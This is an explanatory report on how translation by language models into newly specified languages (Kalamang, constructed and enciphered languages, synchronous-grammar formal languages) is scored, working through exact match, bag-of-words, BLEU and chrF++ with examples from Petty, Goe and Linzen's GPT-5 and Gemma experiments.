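# Scoring language-model translation into a newly specified language: exact match, bag of words, BLEU and chrF++

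## What does it mean to translate into a newly specified language?

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one language into another. Large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of it, translate well between languages that are common in those collections, such as English and French. Most of the world's languages barely appear there, but more than half have both a dictionary and a grammar, as Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) note in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. Researchers have therefore tried putting such descriptions of a language into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers, and asking the model to use them to translate.

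A newly specified language is one that the model did not learn in training and knows only from a description. In the basic form of the task, the model receives grammar rules, a word list and a sentence in a source language, and must translate the sentence into the new language. Researchers then score the output by comparing it with a reference, the translation they count as correct. Exact match accepts only an output identical to the reference. Bag-of-words match accepts the reference's words in any order, while BLEU and chrF++ give partial credit for stretches of text that the output shares with the reference.

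Comparing a translation with a single reference makes most sense when the language's description allows only one answer. The languages that researchers use differ a good deal in how many answers they allow.

### Kinds of new language

The practical reason for this research is to translate little-documented human languages. The best-known case is Kalamang, which has a 500-page grammar book, a dictionary of more than 3,000 definitions and over 3,000 sentences with English translations. Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book helps, a question still in dispute, by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole book, only its translated examples, or only its explanations. They scored the output with chrF++. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues instead retrieved a small selection for each prompt: two dictionary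 entries for each word of the source sentence, three or five similar sentences with their translations, and two passages of grammar where a grammar was available.

A sentence in a human language rarely has just one correct translation, as Šnajdr and colleagues acknowledge. One Kalamang sentence in the grammar book is translated into English as "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." The translation "After he ate, the dog ate the fish" would also be correct, but it would differ from the reference. A fluent speaker could judge such translations, but Aycock and colleagues considered it infeasible to engage proficient Kalamang speakers and relied on the automatic score.

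Constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon, are languages that someone invented on purpose. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects sentences from 21 of them. Some have an entirely made-up vocabulary, while others borrow theirs from natural languages, which affects how new the language is to a model. Anyone who knows English or a Romance language can easily guess the Interlingua words *human* and *dignitate*, but not the Kotava words for the same ideas. A model's training data may also include texts in these languages. Jeong and colleagues searched the training data of one open model for passages from their collection and used the frequency of matches to estimate its exposure. An existing constructed language is therefore only partly a newly specified one, even when the prompt includes a word list. Translation involving a constructed language can also have more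 than one correct answer. For example, Toki Pona has only around 130 words, so one sentence in it can correspond to many English ones.

A model cannot have seen a language that did not exist before the test. In *ConlangCrafter*, Alper, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) had language models invent a sound system, then a grammar, then a vocabulary, and translate ten sentences into the resulting language. There were no reference translations. If the language's description lacked a word that a sentence needed, the model could coin one, and two different coinages could be equally good. The researchers therefore had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether each translation followed the written description, and two doctoral students in linguistics checked a portion of these judgements.

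Enciphering a natural language gives the researcher more control over the answer. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, disguised French and Latin by replacing each letter with another letter or a pair of letters. This hides the vocabulary but keeps the grammar. French *cheval* (horse) has the irregular plural *chevaux*, so in one cipher *jeugzorc* has the plural *jeugzorvàt*, and a model that just adds the regular plural ending gets the word wrong. The prompts contained the necessary dictionary entries and, in some conditions, excerpts from a grammar book or the translated examples from those excerpts. Each of the 1,400 basic test items had its own cipher.

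Marmonier and colleagues picked words with unambiguous translations so that they could mark answers right or wrong. But for Latin they accepted the right words in any order, because Latin word order is fairly free. For French they gave half credit to a translation whose only error was an adjective on the wrong side of its noun. A single correct translation therefore requires fixed word order as well as unambiguous vocabulary.

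Formal languages can meet both conditions. A formal language is a set of strings defined by explicit rules. Its sentences need not mean anything, so there are no paraphrases to consider. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such languages to test whether a model can decide if a string belongs to a language whose rules are in the prompt. Petty, Goe and Linzen (April 2026) studied translation, which requires rules for two languages and a way of pairing their sentences.

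### Synchronous grammars

A synchronous grammar is a set of rules that builds a sentence and its translation at the same time. An ordinary grammar rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols or words. For example, VP → V NP means a verb phrase consists of a verb followed by a noun phrase. A synchronous rule has two right-hand sides, one for each language. Chiang (2006), in *An Introduction to Synchronous Grammars*, uses the rule VP → ⟨V NP, NP V⟩ for English and Japanese, because the verb comes before its object in English and after it in Japanese. With a few vocabulary rules, the grammar builds "I open the box" together with "watashi wa hako wo akemasu".

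The two halves continue to match because their symbols are linked in pairs. A rule that replaces a symbol in one half must also replace the linked symbol in the other. For example, a rule cannot expand the English subject while expanding the Japanese object.

The appendix of Petty, Goe and Linzen contains a complete prompt with a grammar of this kind. By my count, the grammar has 57 rules, of which 26 concern sentence structure and 31 are vocabulary entries. The model must translate the sentence "sirlob rofxew livhuj". The table shows how this sentence and its translation are built from the start symbol S, with one rule per line. The sign ∅ stands for a silent element, which has a place in the structure but adds no word to the sentence.

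| Rule | Source side after the rule | Target side after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| `S → ⟨CP_matrix, CP_matrix⟩` | `CP_matrix` | `CP_matrix` |
| `CP_matrix → ⟨CNULL TP, CNULL TP⟩` | `CNULL TP` | `CNULL TP` |
| `CNULL → ⟨∅, ∅⟩` | `TP` | `TP` |
| `TP → ⟨NP_SUBJ TBAR, TBAR NP_SUBJ⟩` | `NP_SUBJ TBAR` | `TBAR NP_SUBJ` |
| `NP_SUBJ → ⟨PROPN, PROPN⟩` | `PROPN TBAR` | `TBAR PROPN` |
| `PROPN → ⟨sirlob, zatpuj⟩` | sirlob `TBAR` | `TBAR` zatpuj |
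| `TBAR → ⟨T VP, VP T⟩` | sirlob `T VP` | `VP T` zatpuj |
| `T → ⟨∅, ∅⟩` | sirlob `VP` | `VP` zatpuj |
| `VP → ⟨VBAR, VBAR⟩` | sirlob `VBAR` | `VBAR` zatpuj |
| `VBAR → ⟨V OBJ_PHRASE, OBJ_PHRASE V⟩` | sirlob `V OBJ_PHRASE` | `OBJ_PHRASE V` zatpuj |
| `V → ⟨rofxew, tuvrol⟩` | sirlob rofxew `OBJ_PHRASE` | `OBJ_PHRASE` tuvrol zatpuj |
| `OBJ_PHRASE → ⟨DP, DP⟩` | sirlob rofxew `DP` | `DP` tuvrol zatpuj |
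| `DP → ⟨DP_def, DP_def⟩` | sirlob rofxew `DP_def` | `DP_def` tuvrol zatpuj |
| `DP_def → ⟨PROPN, PROPN⟩` | sirlob rofxew `PROPN` | `PROPN` tuvrol zatpuj |
| `PROPN → ⟨livhuj, vacfaq⟩` | sirlob rofxew livhuj | vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj |

The correct answer is "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj". Most of the symbols are standard linguistic labels. CP and TP are layers of the clause, T is tense, DP is a noun phrase with or without an article, and PROPN is a proper name. The TP rule moves the subject to the end of the target sentence, and the VBAR rule puts the object before the verb. The TBAR rule also swaps its parts, but one of them is the silent tense marker, so the visible word order stays the same. Translating each word without reordering would give "zatpuj tuvrol vacfaq", which has the right words in the wrong order.

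The table starts from S, but a translator starts from the finished source sentence and has to work out which rules could have produced it. Conventional programs do this routinely. In the method Chiang describes, the program ignores the target half of every rule, parses the source sentence with the source halves, then restores the target halves to produce the translation. The language model is given the rules as text and has to reach the same result.

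A synchronous grammar can allow more than one translation of a sentence. In one of Chiang's exercises, English "I" corresponds to either Spanish *yo* or no word, and "you" to either *te* or *la*, so "I see you" has four possible translations (own count). Petty, Goe and Linzen avoid this kind of choice by pairing each source word with a specific target word. In the example above, the grammar can derive the subject in two ways, because a name can also enter through the DP rules, but both put "zatpuj" in the same position.

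### The experiment of Petty, Goe and Linzen

The experiment tested three models from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano) and three from Google's open Gemma 3 family, with 12, 4 and 1 billion parameters. Jeong and colleagues were testing newer models, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, in August 2026.

Each prompt contained instructions for reading a synchronous grammar, the full grammar and one sentence to translate, but no example translations. The model could reason in any way before answering, but had to put its translation after a fixed phrase at the end; otherwise the answer counted as wrong. The researchers also told the model that they would judge the accuracy of the output string. Source sentences were 3 to 50 words long.

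Grammar size, the number of rules with vocabulary entries included, ranged from 25 to 10,000 across four tests:

- The size test varied the number of rules, from 57 to 8,037, and the length of the sentence.
- The word-order test kept subject–verb–object order in the source and used three orders in the target: the same one, subject–object–verb, and object–verb–subject.
- The agreement test, which used only the three GPT-5 models, concerned verbs that change form to match another word, as in "she walks" and "they walk". Agreement was present in both languages, in neither, only in the source or only in the target.
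- The script test kept the source in Latin letters. The target was in Latin letters with or without accents and similar marks, in Cyrillic, or in Hebrew with or without the small signs that indicate vowels.

The last three tests also varied grammar size and sentence length. The larger grammars were too long for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The averages in the size test are all consistent with a sample of 240 sentences for each model and grammar size (this report's inference from the printed figures).

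Petty, Goe and Linzen reported exact match, bag-of-words match, BLEU and chrF++ on the same outputs for every condition, which makes their experiment useful for comparing scores. The controlled design also makes the task less like ordinary translation. The grammars have no prepositional phrases and little ambiguity, and no sentence depends on context for its translation. The researchers therefore regard their results as an upper bound on one part of the larger task, the ability to carry out clean, explicit rules.

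### Measuring overlap with a reference

Scores that give partial credit usually count the n-grams that an output and its reference have in common. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words or characters. The reference "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj" contains three one-word n-grams and two two-word n-grams, "vacfaq tuvrol" and "tuvrol zatpuj". The first three-character n-gram in "vacfaq" is "vac", and the next is "acf".

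Suppose a model returns only "zatpuj tuvrol". Precision is the share of the output that also appears in the reference. Both words do, so precision for single words is 100. Recall is the share of the reference that also appears in the output. Here that is two words out of three, or 66.7. Adding extra words tends to lower precision, and leaving words out tends to lower recall.

An F-score combines the two into one number. Writing *P* for precision and *R* for recall, the general form is

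F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

where β sets the weight of recall relative to precision. With β = 1 they count equally, and the example scores 80. With β = 2 recall weighs more, and the missing word pulls the score down to 71.4 (own calculations). For two-word sequences the picture is quite different: the output contains just one, "zatpuj tuvrol", which does not occur in the reference, so precision and recall are both 0.

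## How is each of the four scores calculated?

Exact match compares whole sentences, bag-of-words match compares single words, BLEU compares sequences of words, and chrF++ mostly compares sequences of letters.

One reference in Petty, Goe and Linzen's experiment is "sotkob ir tuh paj gtel bkecgsix mgimokov". Their list of typical errors includes a model output that has all seven words right but puts the last one in second place. The table shows the scores for this output and four others. The unrelated sentence is the reference for another item in the same list, and the replaced word and the misspelling are made up for illustration. All scores for this example and its variants, here and below, were calculated for this report.

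| Output | Exact match | Bag-of-words match | Bag-of-words overlap | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: sotkob ir tuh paj gtel bkecgsix mgimokov | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Last word moved: sotkob **mgimokov** ir tuh paj gtel bkecgsix | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.9 | 83.5 |
| Last word replaced: sotkob ir tuh paj gtel bkecgsix **kurur** | 0 | 0 | 85.7 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| One letter wrong: sotkob ir tuh paj gtel bkecgsix **mgimekov** | 0 | 0 | 85.7 | 80.9 | 88.8 |
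| Unrelated: sgobfuc dfur duvbbat sgobfuc kurur sec | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

Which of these errors is worse depends on the score. BLEU penalizes a replaced word less than a moved word, while chrF++ penalizes it more. Bag-of-words match does not penalize the moved word, but it penalizes the misspelling as much as an unrelated sentence.

### Exact match and bag of words

An output scores 100 on exact match if it is identical to its reference and 0 otherwise, so the score for a set of sentences is the percentage of outputs that match.

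Bag-of-words match is also all or nothing, but it ignores word order. An output scores 100 if every word occurs as many times in it as in the reference, and 0 otherwise. For example, the unrelated sentence in the table contains "sgobfuc" twice, so an output with only one "sgobfuc" would not match it. Petty, Goe and Linzen describe a slightly different comparison in their error analysis, where an incorrect output counts as a word-order error if it has the same *set* of words as the reference. A set does not record repeats, so an output that only dropped one "sgobfuc" would count as a word-order error even though it fails bag-of-words match.

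Identical sentences contain identical words, so bag-of-words match should never be lower than exact match on the same outputs. But in one condition of the agreement test, with a grammar of 25 rules, GPT-5 scores 40.8 on exact match and 28.3 on bag-of-words match. In this condition, the target language marks agreement on verbs and the source language does not, so one source verb corresponds to several target forms. Petty, Goe and Linzen gave credit for any possible translation, whether or not the verb agreed. Judging from these scores, they seem to have done this only for exact match and used a single reference for bag-of-words match.

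Bag-of-words overlap gives partial credit instead. A common form is recall for single words:

overlap = 100 × Σ min(count in output, count in reference) / number of words in the reference

The sum runs over the different words in the reference. Because it takes the smaller of the two counts, repeating a correct word more often than the reference does cannot raise the score. If one word of seven is wrong, the overlap is 6/7, or 85.7%.

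The two bag-of-words scores can be far apart over a whole test. If every sentence has seven words and a model gets exactly one wrong in each, its bag-of-words match is 0 and its overlap is 85.7. Readers can't tell from the name "bag of words" alone which score a researcher used. Chang and Bafna (2025), in *ChiKhaPo*, a set of tests of word knowledge in many languages, use the name for a score with partial credit. They check whether the output contains each word of the reference, and they also accept other forms of the right word. In one of their examples, three of the five reference words earn credit, including one that differs from the model's word in its ending. The overlap under their rules is 60 (own calculation), while the all-or-nothing match would be 0. Chang and Bafna then average over the vocabulary of the language rather than over sentences, so a common word has no more weight than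 a rare one.

### BLEU

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, combines precision with a penalty for outputs that are too short.

BLEU uses four precisions, *p*₁ to *p*₄, for sequences of one, two, three and four words. Each sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule called clipping. For example, if "ir" occurs once in the reference, the output "ir ir ir ir ir ir ir" has a one-word precision of 1/7. Without clipping, the precision would be 7/7.

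BLEU is then the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by the brevity penalty *BP*:

BLEU = 100 × *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Petty, Goe and Linzen write the same formula with logarithms and a weight for each precision. The two versions give the same result when each of the four weights is 1/4.

For the output with the moved word, "sotkob mgimokov ir tuh paj gtel bkecgsix", the steps are:

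- All seven words occur in the reference, so *p*₁ = 7/7.
- Of the six two-word sequences, "sotkob mgimokov" and "mgimokov ir" do not occur in the reference, so *p*₂ = 4/6.
- Of the five three-word sequences, the first two contain one of these wrong pairs, so *p*₃ = 3/5.
- Of the four four-word sequences, again the first two are wrong, so *p*₄ = 2/4.

The product is 0.2 and its fourth root is 0.669. The output is as long as the reference, so there is no penalty and BLEU is 66.9.

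If the last word is wrong instead, the precisions are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, and BLEU is 80.9. It makes no difference whether the wrong word is "kurur" or "mgimekov", since BLEU compares only whole words. The position of the error matters a great deal, though. A wrong word at the beginning or end of a sentence belongs to only one sequence of each length. A wrong word further in belongs to several and spoils all of them. In the seven-word sentence, the effect is as follows:

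| Position of the one wrong word | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First or last | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 80.9 |
| Second or sixth | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 64.3 |
| Third or fifth | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 48.9 |
| Fourth | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0/4 | 0, or 41.1 with smoothing |

So the same mistake can lower BLEU by 19 points or by 59, depending on where it falls. By comparison, chrF++ is 78.5 when "kurur" replaces the last word and 79.9 when it replaces the middle one.

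The brevity penalty is there because precision alone favours short outputs. A model could return only the words it is sure of and have perfect precision. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the penalty is

*BP* = 1 if *c* ≥ *r*, and *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) if *c* < *r*

where *e* is about 2.718. Leaving out the last word of the example gives four perfect precisions and a penalty of *e*^(1 − 7/6), so BLEU is 84.6. Stopping after four words gives 47.2. An output that is too long gets no separate penalty, but the additional words lower its precisions. The correct sentence with one extra word at the end scores 84.1, about the same as the sentence with one word missing.

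### Zero counts and short sentences

If any of the four precisions is 0, their geometric mean is also 0. An output with "paj" replaced by another word has six correct words in the correct places but shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is 0, the same as that of an unrelated sentence.

Smoothing avoids this by replacing the zero with a small positive number. There are several ways to do it. The program SacreBLEU, which Petty, Goe and Linzen used with its standard settings for BLEU, offers three, along with the option of no smoothing. They give quite different results for the output with the wrong middle word:

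| Smoothing | What happens to the precisions 6/7, 4/6, 2/5, 0/4 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | They stay as they are | 0 |
| Floor | The zero count becomes 0.1, so *p*₄ = 0.1/4 | 27.5 |
| Exponential (the default) | The zero count becomes 1/2, so *p*₄ = 1/8 | 41.1 |
| Add-k | All counts and totals above one word go up by 1, giving 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5 | 49.7 |

With exponential smoothing, a second zero would count as 1/4 of a match, a third as 1/8, and so on. Applied strictly, this rule would give even the unrelated sentence in the first table a BLEU of 3.4, but current versions of the program return 0 when no words match.

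Smoothing hardly matters when researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test set, as it was designed to be used. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) observes that zero counts are rare in that setting because at least some four-word sequences will match. The choice of smoothing method becomes important when researchers score single sentences, especially short ones.

A sentence of fewer than four words, such as "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj", contains no four-word sequences, so *p*₄ would be 0/0. By default, SacreBLEU still includes four-word sequences, and smoothing does not help because it applies only when there are sequences to count. A perfect translation of this length therefore gets 0 if it is scored on its own. A setting called effective order uses only the sequence lengths that exist in the output, so the perfect translation scores 100. The word-by-word version in the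 wrong order, "zatpuj tuvrol vacfaq", has precisions of 3/3, 0/2 and 0/1. With effective order and exponential smoothing, these become 1, 1/4 and 1/4, and BLEU is 39.7.

### One BLEU score for many sentences

There are two ways to calculate BLEU for a whole test. One is to score each sentence and average the scores. The other, which is the standard definition, is to add up the matches and totals of all sentences, then calculate the four precisions and the brevity penalty once.

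Suppose a test consists of two sentences. The model translates "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj" correctly and makes the moved-word error in the seven-word sentence. The pooled precisions are 10/10, 6/8, 4/6 and 2/4, and BLEU is 70.7. The average of the two sentence scores is 83.4 with effective order and 33.4 without it. The pooled score is lower than 83.4 because the longer sentence, which contains the error, contributes more sequences.

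Pooling also makes zeros less harmful. If the model gets one seven-word sentence entirely right and only the middle word of another wrong, the pooled score is 72.1 without any smoothing. Averaging the two sentence scores would give 50 without smoothing and 70.6 with exponential smoothing.

Petty, Goe and Linzen label the figures in their tables as means, which suggests that they averaged over sentences. In one condition of their word-order test, with 66 rules and the same order in both languages, GPT-5 translated everything correctly and its BLEU was 100. If they had averaged sentence scores without effective order, even one three-word sentence (the minimum length) among the roughly 240 in this condition would have lowered BLEU visibly below 100. So either they used effective order, or they pooled the counts, or this sample had no sentence that short (own inference).

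### chrF++

Maja Popović first proposed chrF, an F-score for character sequences, and then added words to it. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, defines the extended score in three steps. First, calculate precision and recall separately for sequences of one to six characters, and for sequences of one and two words. Second, average the eight precisions and the eight recalls, with equal weights. Third, combine the two averages, *P* and *R*, into an F-score with β = 2:

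chrF++ = 5 × *P* × *R* / (4 × *P* + *R*)

Petty, Goe and Linzen describe *P* and *R* as word-level precision and recall, but six of the eight components concern characters.

Spaces do not count as characters, so the reference has 34 letters, and the output that replaces its last word, "mgimokov", with "kurur" has 31. The first 26 letters are the same in both. One more letter matches because both final words contain a *k*.

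| Sequence | Matches | Total in output | Total in reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 27 | 31 | 34 | 87.1 | 79.4 |
| 2 characters | 25 | 30 | 33 | 83.3 | 75.8 |
| 3 characters | 24 | 29 | 32 | 82.8 | 75.0 |
| 4 characters | 23 | 28 | 31 | 82.1 | 74.2 |
| 5 characters | 22 | 27 | 30 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| 6 characters | 21 | 26 | 29 | 80.8 | 72.4 |
| 1 word | 6 | 7 | 7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
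| 2 words | 5 | 6 | 6 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| **Average** | | | | **83.3** | **77.4** |

Putting the averages into the formula gives 5 × 83.3 × 77.4 / (4 × 83.3 + 77.4) = 78.5. Recall is lower than precision because the replacement is three letters shorter than the correct word. The score would be 80.3 with β = 1, but it is lower here because β = 2 gives recall four-fifths of the weight.

Some programs calculate an F-score for each of the eight rows and average those instead. For this output the result is also 78.5.

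When the output and the reference have the same number of letters and the same number of words, precision and recall are equal and β has no effect. This is the case for the output with the moved word, whose eight fractions are 34/34, 31/33, 28/32, 25/31, 22/30 and 19/29 for characters and 7/7 and 4/6 for words. They average 83.5%. Moving a word breaks only the sequences that cross its old or new edges, so most of the short sequences survive.

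The misspelled "mgimekov" affects even fewer character sequences. The wrong *e* is one of the 34 single characters and appears in four of the 29 six-character sequences. The two word rows are the same as for a completely wrong word, 6/7 and 5/6, but the character rows raise the score to 88.8. An error in the final letter, which appears in fewer sequences, would give 93.7.

chrF++ ignores spaces when it compares characters. If a model writes "tuhpaj" for "tuh paj" and gets everything else right, all six character rows are perfect and only the word rows lose points, so the chrF++ score is 90.7. For BLEU, the same output has two missing words and one wrong one, and it scores 32.2 with exponential smoothing.

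The unrelated sentence still scores 6.7 because any two sentences in the same alphabet have letters in common. Sixteen single letters match, as do the pairs "ob" and "ec", but no longer sequences do.

Popović chose the settings by comparing scores with human quality ratings of individual sentences translated from six languages into English and from English into Russian. For chrF without words, the average correlation with the ratings was 0.562 with β = 1 and 0.574 with β = 2 or β = 3. Popović chose β = 2 partly because other researchers had found that tuning a translation system on the score with β = 3 made its sentences too long.

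chrF++ adds words to the character score to correct a bias. Popović plotted the scores against the ratings and saw that an F-score based on sequences of up to four words was often too low for good translations, while the character score was slightly too high for some poor ones. Adding single words and pairs to the characters raised the average correlation to 0.585. With sequences of up to four words, it was 0.577. Four-word sequences, which cause BLEU's zeros, had the weakest correlation on their own, 0.414. The gain from adding words was small, and adding single words without pairs worked almost as well (0.583). Single words alone worked slightly better for Russian, but Popović considered the sample too small to decide which version is better.

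### Settings that change the result

The formulas leave some choices open, so two researchers can report different scores for the same output. Post calls BLEU a family of methods. One choice is how many references to use for each sentence. If there are several, a sequence counts as a match if it occurs in any of them. One system's English–Finnish translations scored 22.0 with one reference and 25.3 with two.

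The most common source of differences in BLEU scores is tokenization, the way a program divides text into words and punctuation marks. Post scored one system's translations in 12 language directions, preparing the text in several common ways. The highest and lowest scores for each direction were about 1 point apart on average and 1.8 at most, which is more than the improvement many papers report. Post created SacreBLEU, which tokenizes both the output and the reference so that researchers can't do it in their own way. It also prints a line recording the settings.

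Tokenization matters much more for languages that do not put spaces between words. In an example from the program's documentation, a Japanese translation scores 2.1 with the default tokenizer and 14.5 with one made for Japanese. Tokenization should matter little for the sentences of Petty, Goe and Linzen, at least when they are written in plain Latin letters, because they have spaces between words and no punctuation. The treatment of zeros and short outputs can change their BLEU scores far more, as the seven-word example shows.

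The defaults for the two scores differ in a way that is easy to miss:

| Setting in SacreBLEU | BLEU | chrF and chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence | 4 words | 6 characters; no words for chrF, 2 words for chrF++ |
| No matches at some length | Exponential smoothing | That length counts as 0 in the average |
| Sentence too short for some length | Effective order off | Effective order on |
| Capital letters | Distinct from small letters | Distinct from small letters |

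A three-word sentence is therefore a problem for BLEU but not for chrF++. The program calculates plain chrF by default, and chrF++ only if the user asks it to include sequences of up to two words. In its documentation, one set of English–German translations has a chrF of 52.0, a chrF++ of 49.0 and a BLEU of 20.8. The four precisions behind that BLEU score are 54.4, 26.6, 14.9 and 8.7, so more than half of the words match but fewer than a tenth of the four-word sequences do. Defaults differ in other software. For example, the chrF function in NLTK, a Python language-processing library, sets β to 3, according to its source code.

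## Why do the four scores drift apart as the task gets harder?

With a grammar of 57 rules, GPT-5-mini scores between 97.5 and 99.7 on all four measures. With 4,037 rules, its scores range from 8.3 for exact match to 65.3 for chrF++. Much of this spread arises because exact match requires every word of a sentence to be right, while BLEU and chrF++ score short pieces of it.

### If each word could go wrong independently

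Suppose a model gets each word wrong with probability *e*, whatever happens to the other words. It always produces the right number of words in the right order, and its wrong words do not occur anywhere in the reference. A sentence of *L* words is then perfect only if all *L* words are right:

exact match = 100 × (1 − *e*)^*L*

Bag-of-words match has the same value, because this imaginary model never makes ordering errors. Bag-of-words overlap is 100 × (1 − *e*).

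For BLEU, a sequence of *n* words matches if all *n* are right, so the four precisions are (1 − *e*), (1 − *e*)², (1 − *e*)³ and (1 − *e*)⁴. To get their geometric mean, add the exponents and divide by four:

BLEU ≈ 100 × (1 − *e*)^((1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4) = 100 × (1 − *e*)^2.5

The formula for BLEU no longer includes sentence length. It gives the same score that exact match would give for a sentence of two and a half words. With an error rate of 5% per word, BLEU is about 88 whether the sentence has 5, 20 or 40 words, while exact match falls from 77 to 36 to 13 (own calculations).

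chrF++ is higher still because most of its sequences fit inside one or two words. If words have seven letters, a three-letter sequence touches 1.3 words on average and a six-letter sequence touches 1.7. The average over all eight kinds of sequence is about 1.4 words, so chrF++ is roughly 100 × (1 − *e*)^1.4, or 93 in the 20-word example. Words of five or ten letters give almost the same result. Real scores should be a little higher, since a wrong word usually has some letters in common with the right one. chrF++ also takes ordinary averages, so a very low value for the longest sequences does less damage than in BLEU's geometric mean.

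The table shows what happens to a 20-word sentence as the error rate rises (own calculations).

| Words wrong | Exact match | BLEU | chrF++ | BLEU minus exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 98 | 99 | 16 |
| 5% | 36 | 88 | 93 | 52 |
| 10% | 12 | 77 | 86 | 65 |
| 20% | 1 | 57 | 73 | 56 |
| 50% | 0 | 18 | 38 | 18 |
| 80% | 0 | 2 | 11 | 2 |

The gap between BLEU and exact match is widest when about one word in nine is wrong. At higher error rates, exact match is already close to zero, so the gap narrows as BLEU falls.

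Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used the same formula for exact match and compared exact match with the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an output, which grows roughly in proportion to the error rate. They tested both scores on arithmetic with GPT-3 family models. Accuracy fell approximately geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula implies, while the number of corrections changed much more evenly. They acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but found that assuming independence still reproduced the general pattern.

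### What happens as the grammar grows

Petty, Goe and Linzen report the following scores for GPT-5-mini in their size test. The last two columns are own calculations.

| Rules | Exact match | Bag-of-words match | BLEU | chrF++ | BLEU minus exact match | chrF++ minus exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 77 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
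| 117 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 837 | 57.5 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 94.0 | 21.6 | 36.5 |
| 4,037 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 65.3 | 22.9 | 57.0 |
| 6,037 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 19.7 | 49.5 | 16.8 | 46.6 |
| 8,037 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 13.9 | 44.3 | 12.6 | 43.0 |

Petty, Goe and Linzen note that the gap between exact match and the two overlap scores often grows with difficulty. For GPT-5-mini, both gaps grow up to 4,037 rules, apart from a small dip at 117. After that, they shrink, as expected from the simple formula.

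The other two GPT-5 models show different parts of the same curve. GPT-5 is strong enough that the gap between its BLEU and exact match scores is still growing at the largest grammar size. With 837 rules, it scores 91.2 on exact match and 97.0 on BLEU, a gap of 5.8 points. With 8,037 rules, it scores 48.7 on exact match, 55.8 on bag-of-words match, 78.0 on BLEU and 90.9 on chrF++, so BLEU is 29.3 points above exact match and chrF++ is 42.2 points above it. GPT-5-nano's gap between BLEU and exact match is already past its peak with the smallest grammar. It falls from 39.2 points with 57 rules to 18.2 with 837 and 3.6 with 8,037.

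A small gap between the scores can mean that a model is doing very well or very badly. The claim that the scores drift apart holds up better if one compares their ratios instead of their differences. GPT-5-mini's BLEU is 1.4 times its exact match with 837 rules, 3.8 times with 4,037 and about 11 times with 8,037. The ratio grows because exact match approaches zero faster than BLEU does. But the ratio at 8,037 rules is based on about three correct outputs out of 240, so one more or fewer would change it a lot.

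The scores do not always rank in the same order. With 837 rules, GPT-5-mini's bag-of-words match is slightly higher than its BLEU. Its bag-of-words match is also 22.9 points higher than its exact match, so almost a quarter of the outputs had exactly the right words in the wrong order, an error that lowers BLEU but not bag-of-words match. With larger grammars, the difference between bag-of-words match and exact match shrinks to 5.0 points and then to about 1. This does not show that the model became better at ordering words, because once most outputs contain at least one wrong word, few can have word order as their only error.

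### Errors cluster in some sentences

The independent-error formula explains the general shape of the gap, but it underestimates the number of perfect translations. Under the formula, GPT-5-mini's BLEU of 31.2 with 4,037 rules implies an error rate of 37%. At that rate, only about one 15-word sentence in 1,100 would be perfect, but about 20 of the 240 outputs (8.3%) were.

Short sentences explain part of the discrepancy, because a three-word sentence would still have a 25% chance of being perfect. Petty, Goe and Linzen divided the sentences into five groups by length: 3–8, 9–12, 13–18, 19–22 and 23–50 words. The groups seem to contain about the same number of sentences. If lengths are spread evenly within each group, the formula gives the following results (own calculations).

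| Model and number of rules | BLEU | Error rate implied by BLEU | Exact match from the formula | Actual exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 4,037 | 91.0 | 3.7% | 55 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5, 8,037 | 78.0 | 9.5% | 27 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, 837 | 79.1 | 9.0% | 28 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, 4,037 | 31.2 | 37.2% | 2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, 8,037 | 13.9 | 54.6% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The comparison is rough because the formula ignores smoothing and treats ordering errors as wrong words. But the actual exact match is higher than the formula's estimate in every row, and at least twice as high in the last three. This is probably because errors cluster in some sentences, which leaves more sentences with none.

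If a system translates ten 20-word sentences and gets ten words wrong in total, its word error rate is 5% however the errors are distributed. With one wrong word near the middle of each sentence, exact match is 0 and BLEU is 86. With all ten errors in one sentence, exact match is 90 and BLEU is between 91 and 95, depending on where in the sentence they fall (own calculations, with counts pooled over the ten sentences). Clustering the errors raises both scores, but exact match rises far more, so the gap between them nearly closes.

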